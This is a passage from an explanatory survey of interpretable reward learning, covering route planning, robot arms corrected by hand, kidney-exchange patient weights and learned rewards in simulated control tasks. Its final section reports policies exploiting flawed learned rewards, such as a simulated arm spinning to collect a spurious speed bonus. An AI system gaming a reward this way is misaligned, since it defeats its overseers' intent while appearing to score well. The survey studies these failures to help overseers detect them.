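No overseer could read all 360 million numbers, which would take more than eleven years at one per second without a break. Sorting them by size helps find an error like the one in Nottingham, but if a missing feature slightly changes the numbers for thousands of roads, those numbers may never reach the top of the list. Barnes and colleagues noticed that groups of affected segments often shared the same underlying data fault, and suggested a training penalty that treats related segments as a group. The penalty could also make patterns easier for an overseer to find.

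A number learned for one road also gives no information about any other. A new road has no learned number, and if a second gate is wrongly recorded in another town, training can't offset the error without trips from around that gate. If an overseer added a feature for how often a gate is closed, and measured it properly, one weight would cover every gate. The per-segment numbers are therefore more useful for finding a missing feature than for replacing it.

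The demonstrations also contain errors. Experts with at least five years' experience curating routing data helped clean them, but the researchers still expected the reward to reflect some preferences that drivers did not have.

The app also influences the trips in the data, since they all came from its users, many of whom presumably followed its suggestions. Tran and colleagues object that routes selected by a platform do not necessarily reveal what the population prefers. If drivers follow a bad detour because the app suggested it, they appear in the data as people who like the detour. The Nottingham fault was discovered because enough drivers knew the road and ignored the advice. The same error could last much longer near an airport, where most drivers don't know the roads.

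Even perfect data about drivers would not include what other people want. If drivers save two minutes by cutting through a residential street, training will raise that street's number even if the residents object. So a large positive number could mark a gate that is always open or a shortcut that the residents hate. An overseer has to find out which it is and decide whether the drivers' preference should count.

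In Google's tests, the worldwide share of suggested driving routes that exactly matched the driver's own rose from 42.8% with the hand-tuned reward to 49.6% with the combined one. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. These checks show that suggestions came closer to what drivers do, so the residential shortcut would count as a success.

### Later work on learned routes

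Since 2024, researchers have trained more flexible models of route choice, but these do not make the overseer's task much easier. *Towards Full Candidate Interaction* (2025) describes data from Amap, a Chinese navigation service, for training a neural network to rank routes that a planning program has already found. Each route comes with 62 listed features, and the label marks the candidate closest to the one the user drove. The network combines these named features in ways that are not themselves named. Barnes and colleagues had rejected a similar design that ranked about five candidates, because the driver's actual route was often not among them.

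*SCASRec* (2026) presents a model that generates the whole list of suggested routes. In a live test in a Chinese navigation app, the model replaced a system that used expert-written rules to remove near-duplicates. It showed fewer redundant routes, and its first suggestion matched drivers' choices more often. However, the change also removed rules that an overseer could have read and edited.

In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) trained a network on 131,792 trips in Seoul to estimate each road's travel time as a particular driver perceives it. An ordinary search then finds the route that would seem quickest to that driver. Because many sets of estimates would explain the same trip, they added a training penalty that keeps the estimates near observed travel times, which also makes them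 easier to read. The average overlap with drivers' routes was 0.67, compared with 0.45 for a neural IRL method scored on the best of 30 attempts. Without the penalty, overlap fell to 0.51.

Estimates in minutes can still mislead. One driver took a route of 13.6 minutes when the fastest took 11.5. The model accounts for this by estimating that the chosen route seemed to the driver to take 17.7 minutes and the fastest 25.9. But the driver may have disliked a junction on the fastest route or followed a navigation app, which Kim and colleagues could not check. They also found that the estimates differed from observed times mainly near the driver's route, and inferred that people form views only about nearby roads. The training penalty could produce the same pattern, since changing the estimates for distant roads does little to help the model fit a trip.

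Tran and colleagues propose adding a learned correction to a weighted sum of named features, with training that keeps the correction from duplicating or obscuring the sum. An overseer could read the weights and then inspect the places where the correction is largest, much as the Google researchers did with their per-segment numbers. The review found little evidence on how well learned route models perform after real changes such as tolls and closures. It recommends training a model before such a change and testing its predictions afterwards without retraining it.

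## Robot arms corrected by hand when a feature is missing

A person working beside a robot arm can object by pushing it, much sooner than Google's researchers could by searching millions of learned numbers for errors in their map. The arm's software then has to infer from the push what was wrong, and it may have no feature for what bothered the person.

### From a push to a new weight

Under the most common control method, a robot arm gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path when they let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, instead treat the push as evidence about the reward. Their arm's reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer has listed. Each push changes the weights in four steps:

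1. The software measures the force of the push and bends the planned path in that direction, keeping both ends fixed. The bent path is a guess at what the person wants.
2. It totals each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. It raises the weight of every feature with a higher total on the bent path, and lowers the weight of every feature with a lower total.
4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

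The third step uses a simple rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{bent}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}})$$

$\Phi$ lists the feature totals, and $\alpha$ sets how far a single push can move the weights. The rule comes from much the same assumption as maximum-entropy IRL, that people are more likely to choose a push if it leads to a higher-reward path, after accounting for the effort of pushing.

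Suppose an arm is carrying a mug across a table. Its reward has two features, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, each measured from 0 to 1 over the whole path. The laptop weight starts at zero, so the planned path goes over the laptop. A person pushes the arm to one side and accidentally lifts it a little. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights change as follows.

| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Old weight | New weight |
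|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The push changes a weight and not just one stretch of the path, so it also affects later movements. In an example from Losey and colleagues, an arm that someone has pushed closer to one table also moves closer to the next. An overseer can see which weights each push changed. Here they would find that the table weight fell, although the person had no complaint about the arm's height.

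To reduce such accidents, Losey and colleagues also tried changing only the weight of the feature that changed most (here, distance from the laptop). They tested this on a simulated person who wanted a cup carried lower but tended to pull the arm towards her body by mistake. She corrected the arm during an average of 5.24 time steps when every weight could change, and 3.56 when only one could.

In a study with a real seven-jointed arm, ten participants spent less time and effort correcting an arm that learned from their pushes than one that returned to its planned path. The three tasks were to keep a cup upright, carry it low and avoid a laptop, and in each task the relevant feature was already on the list of features.

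### Pushes that the features cannot explain

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the rule's assumption that the robot already knows the relevant features and only their weights need adjusting. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a case where this was false. Their arm was carrying a mug, and the only feature its software used was distance from the table. A person pushed the arm to keep the mug upright. The pushes also changed the arm's height, so the software kept adjusting the weight on table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

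Changing only one weight at a time does not solve this problem, because the listed feature that changes most is still the wrong one. The person is trying to stop the arm from sacrificing something its reward omits, which is the danger in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The arm cannot learn this from her correction because its reward has no feature for it.

Bobu and colleagues detect the problem by asking how efficient the push was. If someone wants the arm closer to the table, she will probably push it straight down. If she pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, she probably wanted something else. The software finds the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed the listed features by the same amount as the actual push $u$, and compares the two:

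$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2)}$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is the robot's confidence that its features explain the push, and $k$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Suppose the gentlest push has a squared force of 1. If the actual push has a squared force of 1.1, the gap is 0.1. If the actual squared force is 10, the gap is 9 and confidence is 90 times lower.

To interpret these numbers, the researchers collected pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the listed features could explain. From these examples, the software estimates the probability that the features can explain a new push, and shrinks the weight change when that probability is low. In the mug example, this barely changed the table weight, and the path stayed smooth. The arm avoided learning something false, but it still did not learn to keep the mug upright. When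 the probability is low, a robot could also stop and ask for help.

Low confidence can also signal a missing feature when the software learns from full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real arm around a laptop. Distance from the laptop was on the software's list of features, and the software settled on the right weights with high confidence. In a simulated demonstration, the arm kept away from a person's body, but distance from the body was not on the list. The software then rated all the possible weights as about equally likely, at the lowest level of confidence.

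A correction for a missing feature can also look like a correction for a listed one. If a person sitting behind the laptop pushes the coffee away from herself, she also pushes it away from the laptop, so the robot may wrongly attribute the push to the laptop with high confidence. The same kind of spurious correlation caused the route planner's error about turns and schools. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect it to get worse as the robot's range of possible rewards grows, because some reward in that range is then more likely to fit any given push. They suggest more varied input, because even if each push can be explained on its own, eventually no single set of weights explains them all.

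### Teaching the arm a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, or FERL (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), lets a person add missing features to the robot's list. When the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it the missing feature. She does this with *feature traces*, moving the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the laptop feature, she starts with the mug directly above the laptop and draws the arm away until the distance seems comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

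A small neural network learns to give each position a score that falls along every trace. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to one feature instead of the whole reward. Each pair of positions on a trace counts as a comparison, so an average trace of 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. Training also treats the starting points of all the traces as equal to one another, and does the same for the end points. Including these pairs, ten traces of average length yield 7,500 comparisons.

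The software adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero. It then updates the weight with the same rule as before, using the push that the earlier features could not explain. The network scores only this feature, so an overseer can check it separately from the weights, for example by plotting its score across the space the arm can reach.

An expert who knew the algorithm first taught six features on a real arm. The researchers compared the learned scores with the true values at 10,000 positions, many far from any trace. Most features matched well, including distance from the table and keeping a cup upright. The hardest one, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

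The network also trained poorly when it received both positions and orientations, because the two were spuriously correlated. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, depending on the feature, so someone still had to know which kind of input mattered.

Another experiment compared FERL with *deep IRL*, which trains a neural network to produce the reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The deep IRL network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations contained more positions than FERL's traces. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, and it led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

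The advantage was much clearer in the reward than in the arm's behaviour. The published test statistics imply that the choice of method explains about 36% of the variation in reward error, after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, but only about 2% of the variation in the quality of the paths. A faulty reward can produce acceptable behaviour for a while, as happened with the grid-world network that checked only whether a goal was visible.

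The evidence from other people is weaker. Because of the pandemic, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a cursor to drag a simulated arm instead of handling the real one. The researchers described three features to them, and each person gave ten traces per feature. The features they taught were much closer in accuracy to expert-taught features than to an untrained network. Participants who taught well were also more confident that the robot had learned the right feature, even before they saw plots of it.

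The researchers combined these features with an expert's corrections and compared the resulting rewards with those that deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. FERL still came closer to the true reward. But the participants did not set the weights or work out which feature was missing. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for people to teach by moving an arm.

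In a later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people teach every feature from scratch before the robot learns how to combine them. This method usually beat deep IRL, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in the simulator.

### Where a neural reward does better

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, judge FERL less favourably. Their method averages the outputs of three neural networks. It trains them to score a person's demonstration or correction above slightly distorted copies of it, and a preferred path above the rejected one. The networks take any known features as extra inputs.

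They compared this neural reward with FERL and with a fixed-list method that updates weights much as Losey and colleagues did. Ten simulated people taught three tasks to a real arm, each giving one demonstration and 19 corrections. FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature. Each task depended on distance from the goal and one other feature, such as the angle of a cup. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the final path scored than the best path under the true reward. "Neural" in the table is their own method.

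| Features on the list | Carry cup low | Avoid laptop | Keep cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No clear difference | FERL beats neural; fixed list about equal to neural | FERL and fixed list beat neural |
| Goal distance only | Neural beats FERL; no clear difference from fixed list | Neural beats both | Neural beats both |
| Neither | Neural beats both | Neural beats both | Neural beats both |

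So a complete list helps or at least does no harm, and an incomplete one usually hurts, even when FERL tries to repair it.

The tests differ in two ways, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with FERL's success against deep IRL. The deep IRL network learned only from demonstrations, while the neural reward here also learned from corrections to the arm's own mistakes. The FERL researchers also measured reward error across the whole space the arm could reach, while Mehta and Losey measured the path on the task that the simulated person had just taught. A reward that is wrong elsewhere could still produce a good path on that task. But an accurately learned feature should have produced a good path too, so ten traces per feature were probably not always enough.

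In another test, 500 simulated people each cared about three features to different degrees. Each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two paths they preferred. When the feature-based method's list included all three features, it performed better than the neural reward. When one was missing, the feature-based method got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated their choices as information about the other two features. The neural reward, which had no list, then performed better. This is a strong reason for an overseer to test whether the list is complete before collecting more feedback.

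All of these comparisons used simulated people, whose feedback follows a known reward. Mehta and Losey also had 15 real people teach an arm, and their method generally learned better paths than the three others tested. None of the four methods used a feature list, so the study does not show whether real people get better results from a neural reward than from an incomplete list.

The neural reward also has no weights that an overseer can read after a correction. Mehta and Losey warn that they cannot guarantee the robot will learn motions that are safe for people nearby unless designers impose limits. They suggest building these limits, such as a maximum speed or a workspace boundary, into the path planner. An overseer could then at least check the limits, regardless of what the networks had learned.

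### Naming the feature that needs more demonstrations

A robot can learn the wrong weight for a feature already on its list because nobody demonstrated that feature properly. Someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may move it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot cannot determine whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it.

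In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for such features by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations, since people tend to hold a feature steady if they are trying to control it. The software compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore the feature. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task, such as distance from a fork. This saves the person from pointless questions, but if the model wrongly removes a feature, the robot will never ask about it.

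When simulated people at first ignored one of four features, this method recovered the true reward better than asking for demonstrations of randomly chosen features. It was also better when they ignored two, though how much better depended on which two.

The researchers then studied 12 people, six women and six men with an average age of 28.5, who taught a real arm to carry a mug. Every participant tried all three of these conditions, in varying order:

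- *Unguided*: the robot asked for a demonstration and gave no other information.
- *Rollout*: the robot first showed how it would currently do the task.
- *Explanation*: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

Participants knew from the start that the mug should stay upright, low and away from electronics and people. In each condition, they gave three demonstrations for a robot uncertain about people and three for one uncertain about the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, learned a new reward, and used the true reward to evaluate the paths that scored highest under the new one.

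On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards among the test paths, the result improved by an average of 0.021 with explanations, but fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after rollouts. Each average had a standard error of 0.005, and the overall difference between conditions was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < .001). The gap between explanations and each of the other conditions is about 4% of the range, so the effect is clear but small.

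The explanation's benefit depends mostly on how the algorithm used the demonstrations. In the explanation condition, it treated them as evidence mainly about the named feature. Without this assumption, the result fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by letting the algorithm infer what the person was attending to. Participants mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the problem.

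Explanations did not significantly reduce participants' reported workload. Five participants preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked rollouts said it was easier to make a small change to a path the robot had already shown.

The robot's explanation also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. The study therefore shows how people respond to a correct diagnosis, but only the simulations tested whether the software can make one.

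Even a correct feature name can be ambiguous. When the robot was uncertain about "distance to the laptop", some participants showed it a safe working distance and others moved the arm as far away as possible. In the laptop task, the spread between participants on that feature was 0.137 with explanations and 0.062 without guidance. Participants could reply only by moving the arm, whereas someone editing a written preference profile could specify which distance they meant. Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the name with a picture of the intended behaviour.

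### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to express by moving a robot arm. If a cup stands beside a laptop, drawing the arm away from the laptop also draws it away from the cup, so more traces of the same kind will not show which object the person means.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed while a person rearranges a virtual scene until that motion becomes acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, neither the cup nor the robot's posture can explain why the motion became acceptable. Asking people to choose between two routes that separate the effect of turns from that of schools is the same kind of test.

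The study compared FERL with models that take in more information about the scene. The *relational model* receives a hand-built description of each object's type, position relative to the robot's hand, and attributes such as whether it is open or fragile. The *graph models* infer the spatial relations from the objects' positions.

When the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop with a cup beside it, no model could identify the relevant object from motion traces. When trained on scene edits, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one, but the graph models penalized too wide an area and FERL could not connect the feature with the laptop. In a simpler scene without the cup, only the relational model learned consistently from both motion traces and scene edits.

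The graph models did better when the rule depended on an object's condition. The robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, and the researchers added traces with a closed cup to show that position didn't matter when the cup was closed. FERL had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. The graph models' error for the closed cup was close to zero.

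These results do not yet include human participants. The researchers made all the traces themselves and trained each model with five random seeds. They plan a user study to see when people choose to correct the robot and when they choose to correct the scene. Someone also still has to list attributes such as "open" or "fragile" before the robot can learn that they matter.

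## Choosing who gets a kidney from a short list of patient features

People who teach a robot arm usually want its list of features to be complete, but when a system helps decide which patient gets a kidney, people want some features, such as race, left out. According to Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, roughly 100,000 people in the United States need a kidney transplant, and patients live an average of five to ten years on dialysis, which does part of a kidney's work.

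Some patients have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. In a *kidney exchange*, these patients swap donors. Finding the largest set of swaps in a big pool is too complex to do by hand, so several countries use algorithms. Different sets of swaps may help the same number of patients, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) use a short list of named patient features to choose who gets a kidney. They argue that controversial decisions need reasons people can understand, which are hard to get from a system nobody can interpret. Leaving race off the list also stops the reward from using it directly, although the remaining features can still introduce bias.

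### From dilemmas to patient weights

The researchers first asked 100 people online which patient characteristics an allocation policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, but the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour came up 53 times, general health 44 times and dependants 18 times. The researchers kept the top three, leaving dependants out of the feature list because too few people had mentioned them unprompted.

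The researchers then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values produce eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people judged every pair, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each profile its own score.

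| Drinking and other health | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, healthy | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Rare, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Frequent, healthy | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Frequent, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

Each score is the exponential of the reward, so if the reward were a weighted sum of the features, each feature would divide the score by the same factor in every profile. The factors are roughly constant. Being 70 divides the score by 9 to 14, frequent drinking by 6 to 10, and cancer by 3 to 4. Fixed factors of 11, 8 and 3.5 would rank all eight profiles in the same order as the actual scores. A weighted sum fits the pooled answers fairly well, but pooling answers from 289 people can hide the rules that individuals use.

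The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, then uses the scores only to choose among solutions that reach that number. The researchers had not asked survey respondents whether two favoured patients should come before three others, so they did not use the scores to decide this.

In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Match rates were similar across profiles without the scores, but with them the top profile's rate was nearly twice the bottom one's, mainly because of changes among patients in pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made very little difference. An overseer of this system should therefore worry more about the order of the profiles than about the exact scores.

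A single set of scores always favours the same profile, even though some of the 289 people disagreed. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) instead fits a distribution of feature weights to the same answers. Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the software draws one set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

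To evaluate the new method, Freedman recorded where each recipient's profile ranked under the drawn weights, from 1 (best) to 8. The median rank across simulations was 3.24 with the distribution, 3.66 with the single set and 4.06 with equal weights. All three methods matched about 62% of patients. But the ranks come from the same weights that the new method uses to choose patients, so the measure favours it. An individual decision is also harder to justify when a patient's priority depends partly on a random draw.

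### How people said they decided

Freedman's distribution allows people's weights to differ but still relies on the assumption that everyone adds up weighted features. Keswani and colleagues tested that assumption by interviewing 20 members of the US public online between January and July 2024. Thirteen were women, and the group leaned liberal.

The interviewers asked participants to imagine they were on a hospital committee designing new allocation rules. Participants first discussed which patient features should count. They then thought aloud while choosing between patients in three pairs, described by life years gained, dependants, obesity, weekly work hours after the transplant, years waiting and serious past crimes.

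The first pair set two features the participant considered relevant against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which found that many people changed their answers to these pairs from day to day.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. One reasoned that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when they thought death on dialysis became a serious risk. Others ignored differences between patients that seemed small, such as two years on the waiting list.

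How much a feature mattered also depended on the circumstances. Two participants said that child dependants mattered only when the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight in the third pair because the patients were more alike in other ways. Some participants compared the patients on the most important feature first and moved to the next only if the patients were close. Four participants gave each patient points.

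While explaining their reasons, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had dismissed work hours, then treated them as a sign of quality of life. Some participants wanted information missing from the profiles, such as the dependants' ages, how urgently a patient needed the kidney, or whether obesity had a genetic cause.

When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants chose the one with feature weights as the closest to their own, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. An overseer who asked people whether they used a weighted sum could therefore easily be misled if they said yes.

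### What a weighted sum can express

| What people described | Can a weighted sum express it? |
|---|---|
| Some features matter more than others | Yes, through the weights |
| Any dependants count, but not how many | Only if "has dependants" replaces their number |
| Dependants count only if the patient is young | Only with a combined feature, "young and has dependants" |
| Small differences don't count | Not in general |
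| A change of mind | No, apart from wavering over close calls |
| Information that the profile leaves out matters | No, the list needs another feature |

The second row can cause errors that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose someone gives a patient three points for having any dependants and one point for every five years of life gained.

| Patient | Dependants | Years gained | Person's points |
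|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 15 | 6 |

This person prefers B to A and D to C. For a weighted sum to rank B above A, one dependant must count for more than ten years of life. But then C's two extra dependants also outweigh D's ten extra years, so the sum ranks C above D. A weighted sum can match both choices only if it penalises years of life gained.

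Ignoring small differences causes a deeper problem. Suppose someone chooses the patient with more dependants unless the other would gain at least five more years of life. Patient E has two dependants and would gain 10 years, F has one and would gain 13, and G has none and would gain 16. The person prefers E to F and F to G because of their dependants, but prefers G to E because G would gain six more years. These preferences are circular, so no model that gives each patient a single score can fit them, even if the model is a neural network.

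A fixed weight on waiting time has more influence on a choice when the patients barely differ in other ways. The participant who seemed to give waiting time more weight in the third pair may therefore have been using a fixed weight, although Keswani and colleagues treat this case as evidence against fixed weights.

Some changes of mind are also compatible with fixed weights. Boerstler and colleagues showed people the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial pairs, they departed from it 10–15% of the time, mostly when the two patients' weighted sums were close. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts such changes even when the weights are fixed.

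Separate models fitted to the same person's answers on different days agreed on only about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, agreement was about 88%. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed how they decided, although inconsistent answers to close choices could explain some of the gap.

### Learning the rule along with the weights

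Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, replace each weight with a curve:

$$R = h_1(f_1) + h_2(f_2) + \dots + h_n(f_n)$$

Each $h$ converts one feature into points and must either never fall or never rise as the feature increases. The curve for dependants can jump between zero and one dependant and then stay flat. One feature can also determine which curves apply to the others, for example by making dependants count for more when a patient is young. An overseer can plot and read every curve. The model still cannot reproduce circular preferences, such as preferring patient A to B, B to C, and C to A.

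The researchers tested the model on five simulated people, whose rules resembled those from the interviews and used four features: dependants, life years gained, years waiting and crimes committed. They also used answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from real people. For 15 of these people, the patient descriptions had included drinking instead of years waiting. For another 40, they had included work hours and obesity but not crimes. The researchers trained a separate model for each person and tested it on the 30% of answers they had kept out of training.

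| Model | 15 real people | 40 real people | 5 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Curves (new model) | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network predicting the choice | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural score | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The weighted sum here also uses the Bradley–Terry formula. In the last row, a small neural network scores each patient instead. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.

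For the real people, the new model was barely more accurate than the weighted sum. For the simulated people, it was four points more accurate, so it can help when someone does follow such rules. The exception was a simulated person who counted how many features favoured each patient, a method that can also produce circular preferences.

For one real participant, the curves reached 78% accuracy, the weighted sum 76% and the decision tree 70%. The curves indicated that a first dependant mattered much more to this person than a second, and that life gained mattered only for patients without dependants. The weighted sum did not capture either pattern.

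An overseer who checked only accuracy would therefore have little reason to reject the weighted sum. But even rare errors can be unfair if they always affect the same kind of patient. In the example with patients C and D, the weighted sum overrates patients with many dependants.

The curves are also only inferred from people's choices. Cousins and colleagues knew the simulated people's rules and could check that the model recovered them, but they did not ask the real participants whether the curves matched their reasoning. They say the model's readability still needs testing with users.

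### A wrong rule or a missing feature

The route planner failed because its list left out schools. In the example with patients A to D, the list contains everything the person cares about, the measurements are correct and the weights are easy to read, but the rule that combines the features is wrong. An overseer therefore has to check the combining rule as well as the list, the grader and the weights.

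An overseer can tell a wrong rule from a missing feature by checking whether people need to know more about the patients. If people can choose confidently from the listed features and the reward still mispredicts their choices, the rule or its weights are wrong. If they need to ask, for example, how old the dependants are, the list is incomplete. The list is also incomplete if someone has a reason to prefer one of two patients with identical profiles, because that person must be using information that is not on it.

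The repairs differ as well. Changing the rule requires no new facts about patients, because the number of dependants already shows whether a patient has any. Giving every profile its own score, as Freedman and colleagues did, avoids the need to choose a rule, but it is practical for eight profiles and not for thousands. A neural network can also learn a new rule from the listed features, given enough answers. As with the schools, neither method can make up for a missing feature.

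Even when an overseer finds the rule that someone uses, that rule may not be the right one to copy. The participant who considered only whether a patient had dependants, and not how many, gave a moral reason for doing so. Other people may ignore a small difference only to make a hard choice easier, and might want a computer to take that difference into account. Cousins and colleagues leave open whether a system should follow people's actual decisions or an idealised version of them.

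None of these studies used its model in a real allocation system. Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their weights, and say that a real system would need input from patients, donors and hospital staff, and would need to allow for more than two possible ages. Cousins and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 participants wanted any use of AI in this area to be cautious, and most of those recommended significant human oversight.

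The US national kidney exchange already used a feature-based reward in 2020, with weights set by a committee. Its features included which hospital had registered a patient-donor pair and whether the patient had previously donated an organ. Freedman calls the committee's way of setting priorities opaque and ad hoc, so the reward was not easy to audit even though its features were named.

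## Neural rewards and decision trees in simulated control tasks

A score for kidney patients only has to rank existing patients, but a robot's reward is also used to train a policy. Training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that never appeared in a comparison. Simulations are useful for studying this because researchers can write a true reward, use it to generate preferences, hide it while a network learns from those preferences, and then use it to grade the resulting policy. The main experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2024 and used small networks.

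### Accurate rewards and bad policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

For each task, the researchers took a good policy and replaced some share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones, producing 324 runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a neural network on these labels, giving it access to everything the true reward depended on, and trained a new policy on the network's reward for a million steps.

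| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on it | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so the fault was in the learned reward, not in policy training.

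Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the largest dataset did produce a reward that ranked the good policy first.

### How training leaves the data behind

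In Feeding, the true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth in any direction. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the patient from the front. If $d$ is the spoon's position in centimetres in front of the mouth, rewards of $-|d|$ and $-d$ give the same values on nearly all of this data. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ gives −10 and $-d$ gives +10. The network learned something like $-d$, so the policy moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Testing could not reveal the error because the test pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs.

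The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, and the network learned a small bonus for speed. The policy then spun far faster than any arm in the data, fast enough that the bonus outweighed everything else.

Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between rewards based on their correlation. When the distances are converted back to correlations, one of their larger networks had a correlation with the true reward of about 0.91 on the training data and about 0 on the behaviour of its final policy. A smaller network's correlations were 0.89 and 0.28. The larger network therefore looked slightly better before policy training but was worse afterwards.

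Three things made such failures more likely:

- *Distractor features* are inputs that do not affect the true reward, such as the joint speeds in Reacher. The more of them the researchers removed, the better the Reacher policy became. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input.
- *Noisy labels* did damage even when they were rare. When simulated people chose with some randomness, they picked the worse run in under 3% of pairs. The learned reward's test accuracy stayed at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse.
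- *Hidden state* means that the reward cannot see something that influenced people's choices. In a version of Feeding where a reward with full information led to 97.3% success, hiding the food cut success to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy that could not see the food still succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so only the reward needed that information.

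Some natural repairs failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made the policies worse, because they exploited the penalty too. Policies also remained poor after 50 rounds of comparing their latest runs with earlier ones and retraining.

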